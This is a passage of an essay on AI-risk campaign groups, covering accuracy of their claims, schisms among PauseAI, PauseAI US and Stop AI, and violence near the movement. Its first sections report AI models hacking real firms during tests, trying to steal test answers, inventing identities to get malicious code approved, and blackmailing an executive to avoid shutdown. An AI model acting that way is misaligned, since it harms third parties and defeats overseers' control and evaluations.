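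If a qualification were lost at the rate Moussaïd and colleagues measured, one in five per retelling, it would survive two retellings 64 per cent of the time and five retellings 33 per cent of the time. Their figure only indirectly measures the problem, which is people repeating a claim without its qualification, because somebody who forgets the claim altogether misleads nobody. A group can reduce the problem by having volunteers work from a text close to the source, or by wording the claim so that the qualification is awkward to leave out.

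### "The third time in just a few weeks"

WeMove Europe, a campaign organization, names PauseAI as a partner in its petition to the European Union, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026). In August, WeMove wrote that Meta's AI had hacked a real company and that this was the "third time in just a few weeks" that an AI system had "gone rogue, operating beyond human control".

According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company during cybersecurity testing, after a testing firm's mistake gave the model internet access. WeMove's footnote links to a Guardian article on the incident, but WeMove left out the final words of the article's headline, "during testing". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) kept the full headline when it cited the same article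 in a letter about Meta.

WeMove's count of three incidents in a few weeks is too low and covers too short a period. Three companies admitted incidents in that time: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, counted companies this way. But Anthropic alone had disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, so there were already more than three, spread over months. Willison (2026) notes that Google later confirmed hacks by its own model that dated from May.

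The phrase "gone rogue" is harder to judge. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) explained that the AI companies had told their models to hack something, and that the models hit real companies instead of test targets. In the Meta and Anthropic cases, the testing firm Irregular had accidentally left a way out to the internet. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, then tried to steal the answers to their test. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth objecting that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". On the evidence available in early August, WeMove's phrase fitted OpenAI's case fairly well and the other two poorly.

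Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up more than its models, which it thought had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). In September, after a closer look, it concluded that the models had been misaligned, because they had explained away signs that the targets were real and had recklessly kept going to finish their task. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic regretted having made "such strong claims" about what its models believed. OpenAI acknowledged "dangerous actions that no human directed" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

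These findings bring the evidence closer to WeMove's wording, though WeMove couldn't have known about them when it launched the petition. They don't cover Meta's case, and Meta has disclosed little about it. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. But a careful campaigner who repeated Anthropic's July account would have passed on a reassurance that the company later withdrew. To stay accurate, a group can't rely on the companies' accounts alone, and it has to recheck its claims when new evidence comes out.

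The loose wording probably did little harm with politicians, some of whom talk the same way. The Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) also says that OpenAI's models "went rogue". The wording matters more in an argument about remedies. If a testing firm left a gap in its security, an opponent can reply that the answer is better security, and a campaigner who has never heard of the gap won't know how to respond.

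Two other sentences in the petition are easier to attack. WeMove wrote that nobody checks the companies' work before release, but one of its footnotes cites an article about tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that checks models before release. Meta's hack happened during a check by an outside firm. WeMove also wrote that the people building AI had called for governments to slow the race, when "Pacing the Frontier" had asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. The petition's claim that AI systems can pretend to be real people is well supported, because the institute had caught an agent inventing online identities to get malicious code approved.

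### "Three in three weeks"

In March, *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) gave the same kind of count, listing three incidents from the previous three weeks. Krueger, who founded another AI-risk group, Evitable, argued that one incident was a curiosity but "three in three weeks is a pattern" (reproduced in JBizNews).

One of the three involved Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta and whose AI agent deleted her emails while ignoring her orders to stop. Krueger's article, published on 27 March, dated this to two weeks earlier, but The Canary reproduces Yue's post about the incident from 23 February, more than four weeks before the article came out. Publication of the article may have been delayed.

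The error weakens an argument that depends on how close together the incidents were, though it doesn't make Yue's experience less real. Counts of recent incidents are generally easy to get wrong. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July, but warns that some came from working through older reports. Campaigners can avoid this problem by giving the date of each event.

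### Half of AI researchers

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 738 replied. It asked only some of them for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 162 people who answered gave a median estimate of 10 per cent.

The following March, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two campaigners, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, wrote in the New York Times that more than 700 researchers had been asked about AI risk and half had put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. A reader would reasonably assume that about 350 people had said so, but the real number was nearer 80. In a talk that spread widely online, Harris and Raskin attributed the estimate to half of all AI researchers and left out disempowerment,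 so it seemed to refer only to extinction.

The general claim held up better than its details. In a much larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts got replies from 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. It is therefore fair to attribute this concern to "many AI researchers", though most of the people invited didn't reply and the survey is now three years old. But "Scientists say there is a 10 per cent chance" would misrepresent the results, because the answers varied enormously and the median was 5 per cent when AI Impacts left out the phrase about control.

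### How AIDS activists learned trial design

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in 1987 and became famous for theatrical protests. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes demonstrations by more than a thousand people at each of the two federal agencies that approved drugs and ran trials. The protests got officials to listen, but some of the activists had to learn the science before they could criticize the design of a particular trial.

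Mark Harrington, who became one of their leaders, had studied German art and film. He stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers a foot high and read it about ten times before it made sense. Their early efforts were often poor. One virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated contributor.

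The activists' best-known argument was that strict rules about who could join a trial could make the data worse. Researchers preferred patients who had taken no other drugs, because differences in the results would then be easier to interpret. Terry Sutton, who had an infection that could blind him, couldn't join one trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Activists pointed out that desperate patients lied to get into such trials or secretly took other medicines once they were in. Some medical researchers already favoured trials that resembled ordinary treatment, and the activists took their side. By the mid-1990s activists were full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research.

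AIDS activists had advantages that AI-risk groups lack. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, so they had to deal with people who could say what patients wanted. An AI company doesn't need a protester's cooperation to train a model. *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a Times Higher Education review of Epstein's work, adds that nothing motivates people to learn science like a life-threatening disease. Most AI-risk volunteers believe they are in danger, but few feel it the way a sick person does.

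Knowing the science didn't stop activists from claiming too much, either. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) describes a trial of the drug AZT in about 1,500 people who had HIV but no symptoms of AIDS. In just over a year, 33 people on a placebo developed AIDS, compared with 11 on a low dose and 14 on a high one. The researchers warned that the benefit might not last and that patients might not live longer. Project Inform, a treatment group in San Francisco, nevertheless wrote that the result should sound "the death knell" for the views of AZT's opponents. American health officials also recommended the drug widely. European researchers continued a similar trial until 1993 and found no lasting benefit from starting AZT early.

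### When the experts leave

ACT UP's members varied widely in their scientific knowledge. They called the activists who focused on research the Science Club, and *How ACT UP Changed America* (2021) describes the club as a kind of academy within the organization. In January 1992, some of these activists left to form the Treatment Action Group.

When the experts left, ACT UP lost many of the people who could tell whether a claim about a drug was true. The experts could no longer summon hundreds or thousands of angry demonstrators, which Epstein thinks was part of the reason researchers had listened to them. The writer Sarah Schulman, an ACT UP member, sees the departure as a sign of the group's declining vitality, according to Schneps Media. Illness, death and exhaustion were also shrinking the group, so the split alone can't explain the decline.

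Uneven knowledge had caused trouble before anyone left. A member who can't follow a discussion of trial design can't judge whether the negotiators got a good deal, and has to either trust or suspect them. An AI-risk group has the same problem if only three of its members understand how companies test models. Harrington's glossary was an easy partial remedy, because it let other members follow the argument even if they never joined it.

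### Extinction Rebellion's billions

In August 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that climate change would kill six billion people this century and that science predicted it. Climate Feedback, a website where scientists review claims in the media, asked researchers about the prediction, and they knew of no published study that supported it. In October the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil pressed another spokesperson, Zion Lights, on the group's claim that billions would die. She conceded that some scientists disputed the claim but insisted that the deaths were coming.

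Sarah Lunnon, also speaking for the group, cited the climate scientist Johan Rockström. The Guardian had quoted him as doubting that a world four degrees hotter could support "a billion people or even half of that". Rockström had actually said "eight billion", and the newspaper later corrected the article. The corrected remark is still alarming, but it was one scientist's judgment about an extreme case, not a prediction of how many people would die.

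Harrington's first talk had also been full of errors, but he gave it to researchers who could correct him, and he had time to improve before much depended on his accuracy. Extinction Rebellion's spokespeople had to defend their number in front of a national audience, and nobody in the loosely structured group had clear authority to withdraw it. It is unknown how much support the group lost over the dispute, because the Canning Town protest angered the public in the same month as Lights's interview.

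### What AI groups do about errors

Most of the AI groups' known safeguards apply before anyone makes a claim. PauseAI provides messaging guidance and training, for example, and ControlAI relies on staff to write its claims. These safeguards can miss text written by a partner. WeMove's petition, for example, asks for a "temporary pause", although PauseAI had stopped using the word "temporary" almost a year earlier. Either nobody at PauseAI checked the petition or somebody let the wording pass, and a false technical claim could get through in the same way.

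It is unclear whether any of the groups asks outside experts to review its technical claims or has a written procedure for correcting them. PauseAI told its signatories when it dropped the word "temporary", and the same method would work for a factual error. Anthropic's September statement is a useful model because the company repeated its earlier claim, explained what was wrong with it and gave the new evidence.

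A group could also keep a short sheet of claims that anyone may use, with a source and a date for each. These entries would cover the examples above:

| Tempting version | Sentence to use | Why the extra words matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI has gone rogue three times in a few weeks | In July and August 2026, three companies admitted that their AI had hacked real organizations during tests | The hacks took place over months, and the companies had told the models to hack test targets |
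| Nobody checks AI before its release | Companies and outside testers check new models, but some of those tests led to real hacks | A government institute and private firms do test models |
| Scientists say there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill us all | In a 2023 survey, more than a third of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction | The researchers disagreed widely, and most of those invited didn't reply |
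| AI blackmails people to stay alive | In a 2025 test, AI models blackmailed an invented executive to avoid being shut down | Researchers designed the situation, and nobody was harmed |

A volunteer who reads from the sheet is one or two retellings from the source instead of five. Somebody has to be responsible for the sheet, with the power to withdraw a claim and a list of the chapters and partners to notify. At least one reviewer should be a researcher who doesn't support a pause, because people who share the group's conclusion are more likely to let through an error that supports it. The review would take a few days, so during a surge a group might have to campaign on its existing claims until the new ones have been reviewed.

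### Can supporters leave the argument to experts?

Some organizers would reply that none of this matters much for ordinary supporters. A politician who gets a thousand letters learns that a thousand voters are worried, and can ask a specialist about the details. ACT UP's history partly supports this, since demonstrators who had never read a trial protocol helped the experts get heard. In the Belgian experiments, the size and unity of a protest also influenced politicians, and neither depends on technical knowledge.

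But concern is weak evidence of danger. Moussaïd and colleagues found that alarm keeps spreading even after the facts behind it have been lost, so a politician can't tell from voters' letters alone whether they are responding to a real risk or a rumour. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, an experiment on AI health advice, found that coverage stressing the risks made people see generative AI as more dangerous. Exaggerated claims can therefore produce concern too, and opponents will look for them.

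The reply works best for supporters who only express concern. "I'm worried that companies will lose control of AI, and I want you to support a pause" contains no technical claim that a reporter could disprove. A writer who adds a statistic to sound more convincing risks getting it wrong. Template letters often encourage this, and one wrong number in a template goes to every office that receives the letter. A group could leave statistics out of its templates and put a link to the sheet at the bottom.

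A neighbour at a stall or a legislator's assistant may also ask supporters why anyone thinks AI could escape control. "Ask the experts" is a poor answer from someone who has just asked for a signature. Supporters need one example they can explain properly, including its main limitation, and permission to admit that they don't know the rest. They also need the name of someone in the group who will answer any remaining questions that evening.

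## Why groups split

The researchers who left ACT UP in 1992 still wanted the same drugs as the members who stayed. AI-risk groups have also split while agreeing on the danger and much of the remedy. In 2024 the founders of Stop AI left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders because of how those leaders talked about people who work for AI companies.

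### Research on schism

The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in their classic account, *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), that whether a group grows, declines or splits depends on conditions that vary from group to group. They were replying to Michels, who had expected every large organization to end up serving its own officials.

They thought a group was more likely to split if its members came from different social backgrounds, or if its leaders' authority rested on doctrine. When leaders hold their position because they claim to know what the cause requires, a member who questions their tactics also questions their right to lead, whereas a treasurer can lose an argument about the budget and remain treasurer.

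Zald and Ash also distinguished inclusive organizations from exclusive ones. An inclusive organization asks little of a new member beyond general support. An exclusive one may put recruits through a long trial period and expect them to obey and to put the cause before their other commitments. Zald and Ash expected exclusive organizations to split more often because they tend to drive out members who disagree, whereas inclusive ones can keep them.

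Binding rules help a group maintain message discipline by keeping out people who would change the demand, but they also oblige leaders to act against dissenters whom a looser group could ignore. Zald and Ash proposed their ideas from cases they knew, though, and didn't test them on a sample of groups.

In *The Impact of Environmental Factors on Factionalism and Schism in Social Movement Organizations* (1997), Deborah Balser compared four American organizations that had split: the American Federation of Labor, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, Students for a Democratic Society and the radical environmental group Earth First! She argued that internal disagreements were only part of the explanation, and that four outside factors also mattered: new political opportunities, pressure from the authorities, the supply of money and relations with other organizations.

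A new opportunity can divide a group, as it did the American Federation of Labor. Its leaders preferred to organize skilled workers by craft, while a minority wanted everyone in a factory to join the same union. In 1935 a new federal law protected the right to organize, which made it much easier to recruit millions of factory workers. The minority formed a committee to recruit them, and the federation eventually expelled the unions involved. Earth First! faced pressure from the authorities instead. The FBI infiltrated it and in 1989 arrested several activists, including a co-founder, Dave Foreman, who left the group the following year.

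All four of Balser's organizations split, so her comparison can't show how many others came under the same pressures and stayed together. Her work and Zald and Ash's are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting a break. They suggest the first five of these questions, and the sixth is a practical addition:

- Do the two sides come from different backgrounds or want different things from the group?
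- Have leaders turned a disagreement about tactics into a matter of principle?
- Are the rules strict enough that leaders must either punish a dissenter or ignore their own rules?
- Has an outside event, such as an arrest, a scandal or a political opening, made it more costly to stay together?
- Do the two sides depend on different donors, allies or audiences?
- Could the dissenters carry on easily without the group?

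### Stop AI and the law

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Fortune in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had pushed for illegal civil disobedience, so she "kicked them out." PauseAI gave Transformer a milder account, saying that its leaders wouldn't allow illegal action but not mentioning an expulsion.

Both accounts come from organizations called PauseAI. Kirchner and Reichstadter don't appear to have published a detailed account of their own, so it isn't clear whether they would say they were expelled or they left. Stop AI disputes any suggestion that it was founded to use violence, and said publicly in April 2026 that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". The 2024 disagreement was therefore about whether peaceful protesters should break the law, as many successful movements have done.

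Zald and Ash's conditions fit this case better than Balser's. Reichstadter had a long history of civil disobedience. In 2022, according to Goldman, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He brought a method from another movement to a group that had ruled it out. Leaving was also easy, because a few people can block a door without a federation's support. In 2024 the AI groups were too small to face much pressure from police or donors, so outside events probably played little part.

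Because of the separation, PauseAI had much less to explain when protesters from the other group were jailed. Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 San Francisco authorities booked him into the county jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail after locking OpenAI's doors, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). The headline calls Kaufmyn the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, which presumably means the first to serve a sentence. A PauseAI volunteer meeting a legislator that week could truthfully say that both protesters belonged to a different organization.

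Stop AI then split too. It says it removed both founders in 2025. Goldman reports that during an internal dispute Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence, but doesn't explain why the group removed Reichstadter. By April 2026 five people led the group together. The split from PauseAI had settled whether members could break the law, but Stop AI still had to enforce nonviolence.

### PauseAI's statement

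PauseAI's chief executive announced the second break in an email to supporters around the beginning of September 2026, and people were arguing about the email online by about 4 September. In June, PauseAI's leaders had still described PauseAI US neutrally in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, as a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach.

PauseAI wrote that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership." This applied to the leaders, not the organization's volunteers, and the word "current" left room for a reconciliation under new leaders. PauseAI added that it looked forward to building more with its supporters, including those in the United States.

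The stated reason was a rule about criticism. PauseAI wrote that it endorses "pointing out harmful actions" but condemns attacks on people's character. It said such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence and would not win over the people it wants to bring into discussions. It also argued that a movement that relies on shaming people won't gain broad support or last. PauseAI believed the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, and that campaigners should make it easy for people to do so.

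PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* similarly calls for community members to be open, respectful and welcoming, and to act in good faith. It treats respectful dialogue as the foundation for a pause.

Outside pressure clearly played a part this time. In April, reporters questioned both PauseAI and PauseAI US after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In June, PauseAI asked the AI safety community for money, and readers of its appeal wanted to know about PauseAI US. One wrote that nobody could judge PauseAI without understanding what the American group did. A PauseAI staff member promised that the organization would say more, and the break followed about two months later.

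PauseAI also needed help from people who were wary of activists. In a comment on its reputation, Fournes wrote that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground. An organization that hopes to reassure such people has good reason to worry about a group sharing its name that publicly denounces their colleagues. The principle may still have been sincere, since people can believe in something that also helps them raise money.

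PauseAI's own rules had also changed. Until March 2026 it had no federation charter and could treat Elmore's approach as a difference in style. Once it required every chapter to accept a code of conduct and shared values, it became harder to explain why a group with almost the same name could ignore them.

### Elmore's case for confrontation

PauseAI US doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point answer, but Elmore had defended her approach before the break. In an essay on 27 June, she argued that campaigners who hold back from criticizing the builders of dangerous AI put the builders' comfort above everyone else's safety. Two days later she wrote that everyone she had called out had already made a conscious choice to side with an AI company. On social media she denied that there was a right way to deliver the criticism, arguing that its targets don't want to hear that they are doing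 wrong.

According to a critic of her approach, Elmore reasons that the world faces an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public callouts bring in donations and recruits.

The last claim would be the easiest to test. PauseAI US could compare donations and volunteer applications in the week after a callout with those in an ordinary week, but it doesn't seem to have published these figures. PauseAI hasn't published figures on people who stayed away because of the callouts either. Callouts could plausibly attract some people and deter others at the same time, since a remark that attracts an angry volunteer may put off a cautious researcher.

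*The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with Elmore, describes how a prominent researcher at a grantmaking organization announced that he was joining Anthropic. Elmore's published comment was "Sellout". This one-word callout condemns both the decision and the man who made it, so it is hard to see how a group could allow the first criticism and forbid the second.

Both sides had now made the dispute a matter of principle, as Zald and Ash would have expected in a split. PauseAI tied the callouts to nonviolence, which left less room for compromise than saying they weren't working and asking for fewer. Elmore left little room either, because someone who believes that politeness betrays the whole world can't easily agree to be polite some of the time.

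### Can a campaign avoid judging people?

Some outsiders thought PauseAI had chosen the wrong rule. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* argues that moral judgments normally apply to people as well as their actions. On this view, campaigners seem not to believe their own warning if they say a company may kill everyone but won't criticize the people running it.

Critics of the email also argued that people have to judge one another's character to decide whom to work with, and that it is odd to treat this as a form of violence. Legislators have to make a similar judgment when a chief executive promises to stop if a model proves dangerous, because they must consider whether that person keeps promises. Elmore's next podcast after the email, a 5 September interview with the scientist Gary Marcus, was about this sort of judgment. According to Elmore, Marcus isn't ready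 to support pausing AI in general but wants to pause OpenAI because it can't be trusted.

PauseAI's defenders replied that a judgment can be fair and still do no good. One compared the movement to a couple in counselling, who are more likely to reconcile if they discuss what each of them did than if one calls the other a bad person. The comparison fits a researcher who might change sides better than it fits a company, whose leaders may have no intention of reconciling with protesters.

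A more practical proposal was that individuals may judge people's character, but organizations should state only what they can verify. An organization could point out that Sam Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive after the board tried to use its power to dismiss him. A member could add "I don't trust Sam Altman" on their own behalf. Hundreds of volunteers may repeat what an organization says, and none of them can check what Altman is thinking.

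This is a better rule than PauseAI's. It follows the same standard as a sheet of checked technical claims, and nobody has to decide whether a statement criticizes someone's actions or their character. It would also let a group publish a record of broken promises, which is often more damaging than an insult. It works less well for leaders, though, because readers will take what Elmore posts under her own name as the view of PauseAI US. She would have to follow the organization's rule even when speaking for herself.

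Strangely, PauseAI's rule would also seem to permit calls for prosecution, since these concern what people did. In an earlier essay, Elmore imagined AI developers on trial after a disaster, and compared their likely defence, that they had broken no law, with that of the Nazi defendants at Nuremberg. Yet a safety researcher inside an AI company might find a future trial more threatening than an insult, and might stop sharing evidence that campaigners could show to politicians.

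People who discussed the break disagreed about such trials. Some thought asking for a fair trial was the opposite of calling for violence, because it leaves the verdict to a court. Others objected to punishing people for something that was legal when they did it. They also warned that opponents who expect punishment have a strong reason to keep fighting.

### Two bodies with one name

PauseAI's brand licence didn't settle this, because a licence binds only a group that accepts it. PauseAI has been a registered foundation in the Netherlands since February 2024, and PauseAI US is an American charity with its own tax number. By the time PauseAI issued its charter in March 2026, PauseAI US already had its own staff, donors and local groups. In its email, PauseAI withdrew an endorsement but didn't mention a licence, which suggests that there wasn't one to withdraw.

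PauseAI could try to claim the name as a trade mark, but it might well lose, because in American law rights in a name come largely from using it in the United States, and PauseAI US had been doing that for years. Even a strong case would take money that PauseAI badly needed elsewhere. PauseAI would also have to sue fellow campaigners in public, soon after telling its supporters that the movement shouldn't run on personal drama.

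The shared name had caused trouble for both groups. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's international chat server. Elmore was on her way to lobby in Washington when reporters began asking her about him, and she had to explain that PauseAI US organized its volunteers elsewhere. People also mistook Elmore's posts for PauseAI's views. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* told PauseAI's leaders that the public doesn't see the two groups as distinct, because whatever one does reflects on the other.

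Several people therefore suggested that PauseAI change its name. This is the only remedy it could carry out without a judge or Elmore's consent. But PauseAI would lose three years of public recognition, and chapters in more than a dozen countries would need new banners, websites and accounts. It would also leave the better-known name to the group whose conduct it objects to. A rename would have been much easier in 2024, when there were fewer chapters and fewer people had heard of either organization.

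### What has happened since

Neither organization appears to have changed its name, and the break came only days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. An American who searched for PauseAI during the September surge would therefore have found two organizations, one of which had just disowned the other's leaders. The person who published the email had already called the situation really confusing for volunteers and newcomers.

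PauseAI continued to address Americans even though it no longer endorsed the leaders of the main American group called PauseAI. In a September appeal headed "Crunch Time is Now", Fournes urged people to contact journalists and politicians, ideally by volunteering for an existing organization. The appeal suggested that Americans ask President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

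Those supporters can join other groups. Humans in Control trains volunteer leaders, Irreplaceable ran the October walkout, and Stop AI still protests in San Francisco. In November, Gates published a roundup of grassroots AI safety groups, the kind of guide volunteers had asked for after the break. The organizations wrote most of the entries themselves, so a newcomer would still have to find out how the groups get along. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US has said how many American volunteers left or changed sides.

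It is also unclear how donors reacted to the email. In the summer, before the break, Fournes reported that a large donation should keep PauseAI going for another two months, until about December. If its money ran out, PauseAI planned to go back to relying on volunteers.

PauseAI US had expected to spend about $440,000 a year and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. Some predicted that Elmore's reputation would now scare off donors and force the organization to close. Others thought her bluntness attracted people tired of more cautious groups. Nobody has published accounts that would show who was right.

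### When a split helps

Gamson found that groups with splits tended to fail, but some of the best-known splits had very different results. After the American Federation of Labor expelled the factory unions, they formed a rival federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations. The two competed hard for members, and American union membership more than doubled between 1935 and 1941. The new labour law and the economic recovery also contributed to this growth, but the split plainly didn't prevent it. The federations merged again in 1955.

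Students for a Democratic Society broke up at its convention in Chicago in 1969. Two factions each claimed to be the real organization and kept using its name. One soon turned to bombings, and within about a year little remained of the national organization. The student factions were fighting over the same name and the same members, whereas the labour federations had different names and, at first, recruited different kinds of workers.

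A split can also save time that members would otherwise spend on the quarrel. Suppose 20 organizers each give 20 hours every ten weeks, and a dispute takes up 80 of those 400 hours, leaving 320 for campaigning. If three organizers leave and the dispute ends, the group has 340 hours, a gain of 20. Explaining the break to volunteers and reporters might take 100 hours, so the group would need five ten-week periods, almost a year, to make up that time. If five organizers leave, the group has only 300 hours and is worse off until it replaces them.

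These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a group should ask, before it splits, how many people would leave and whether the quarrel would really end. The movement as a whole loses less if the people who leave keep campaigning elsewhere, as Stop AI's founders did.

PauseAI's leaders accept that a movement needs different kinds of groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, they draw on the strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that lasting movements need several roles filled at once and tend to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. Their plan includes radical activists who make bolder ideas acceptable to discuss. By that reasoning, a group that confronts people at AI companies could help PauseAI, as long as nobody mistook it for PauseAI.

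PauseAI's separation from Stop AI largely met that test. The two groups have different names, demands and limits on what members may do, and a volunteer can tell which one to join. News reports still mention them together, but PauseAI doesn't have to discipline people who lock doors. The break with PauseAI US has helped less so far. PauseAI no longer has to defend Elmore's posts to its members, but it still has to explain to everyone else that the posts aren't its own.

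The two organizations could still agree on a few practical matters without settling who was right. Each could state at the top of its website that the other is separate, give reporters the other's contact details when a question reaches the wrong office, and redirect new volunteers who have clearly joined the wrong group. PauseAI could prevent the same problem elsewhere by requiring any new national group to sign the charter before building a following under its name.

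## Violence at the edge of a movement

A group can hold its chapters to a charter, but not a stranger who posts in its public chat room or a founder who stops believing in the rules. AI-risk groups faced both problems within five months. In November 2025, Stop AI expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner after an alleged assault and warned the police about him. In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server.

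### Sam Kirchner

On 16 November 2025, Stop AI's organizers argued about the wording for a demonstration, and Kirchner walked out. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected as leader less than three weeks earlier, says Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Hall says Kirchner apologized the next morning but said he had given up on nonviolence. Kirchner doesn't appear to have given his own version, and no court has ruled on Hall's.

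Members called the police that Monday, without result. They stayed in touch with Kirchner until Thursday evening, and Stop AI later said it hadn't considered him an immediate threat. On Friday he missed a court hearing over a protest at OpenAI's doors. Members found his home unlocked and empty, contacted the police again and warned the main American AI companies.

Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. But Goldman reports that people who called the police that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and to remove their badges when they left. A member of OpenAI's security team told them there was no sign of an active threat.

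A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The warrant was for missing the hearing, not for the alleged assault. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. In July, Kahan (2026) in the Israeli news site ynet still described the disappearance of a leading activist, presumably Kirchner, as a mystery. There is no public evidence that he has attacked anyone since he vanished.

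### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Less than an hour after the fire, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They charged him with an explosives offence and with possessing an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California prosecutors added charges including two counts of attempted murder. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads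 not guilty*, 2026).

The public defender for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and has since said that the man was suffering from acute psychosis. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were investigating whether he had help. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which appears to be the latest published account of the case, a judge on 8 July set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. He had pleaded not guilty by then.

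Some online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described a much weaker connection: he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous", according to OPB. Elmore said he never held an official role.

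He had also joined Stop AI's public forum. Stop AI says he introduced himself, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. KRDO reported that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

### Who gets in, and who gets a role

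A group that wants thousands of newcomers can't interview everyone who joins its chat server. Suppose 10,000 people join and one of them will turn violent. Suppose also that the moderators are good enough to recognize nine in ten dangerous people and wrongly suspect only one in a hundred harmless ones. They would suspect about a hundred harmless people and, probably, the dangerous one. If they banned them all, the group would lose about a hundred harmless members, and the dangerous person would still be at large.

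Real messages are also hard to judge. In December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This sounds ominous after the attack, but thousands of peaceful campaigners could have written it. The following September, PauseAI titled its own appeal to supporters "Crunch Time is Now".

Screening people when they join would therefore have caught neither man. A group can still have a clear rule against violence in its public channel, with moderators who enforce it, and do its organizing elsewhere. PauseAI US organizes away from the federation's server, so a stranger there doesn't learn its plans. This protects the group's work, but it wouldn't have made Altman any safer.

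A group can ask more of people who represent it. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law. It also checks signs at its protests and rejects any with blood or figurative language that someone could take as a threat. These rules might stop a reckless volunteer from frightening people, but Moreno-Gama never reached the point of signing anything. Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him, so they would have learned nothing new if he had signed.

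It did help that Kirchner didn't control everything. Someone else could refuse him the money, and members had recently elected a leader who wasn't a founder. A group that requires two people to approve any payment or access to members' details is protected even if it has misjudged one of them. This matters most for founders, because nobody vets them and they often hold all the passwords.

### Noticing a change

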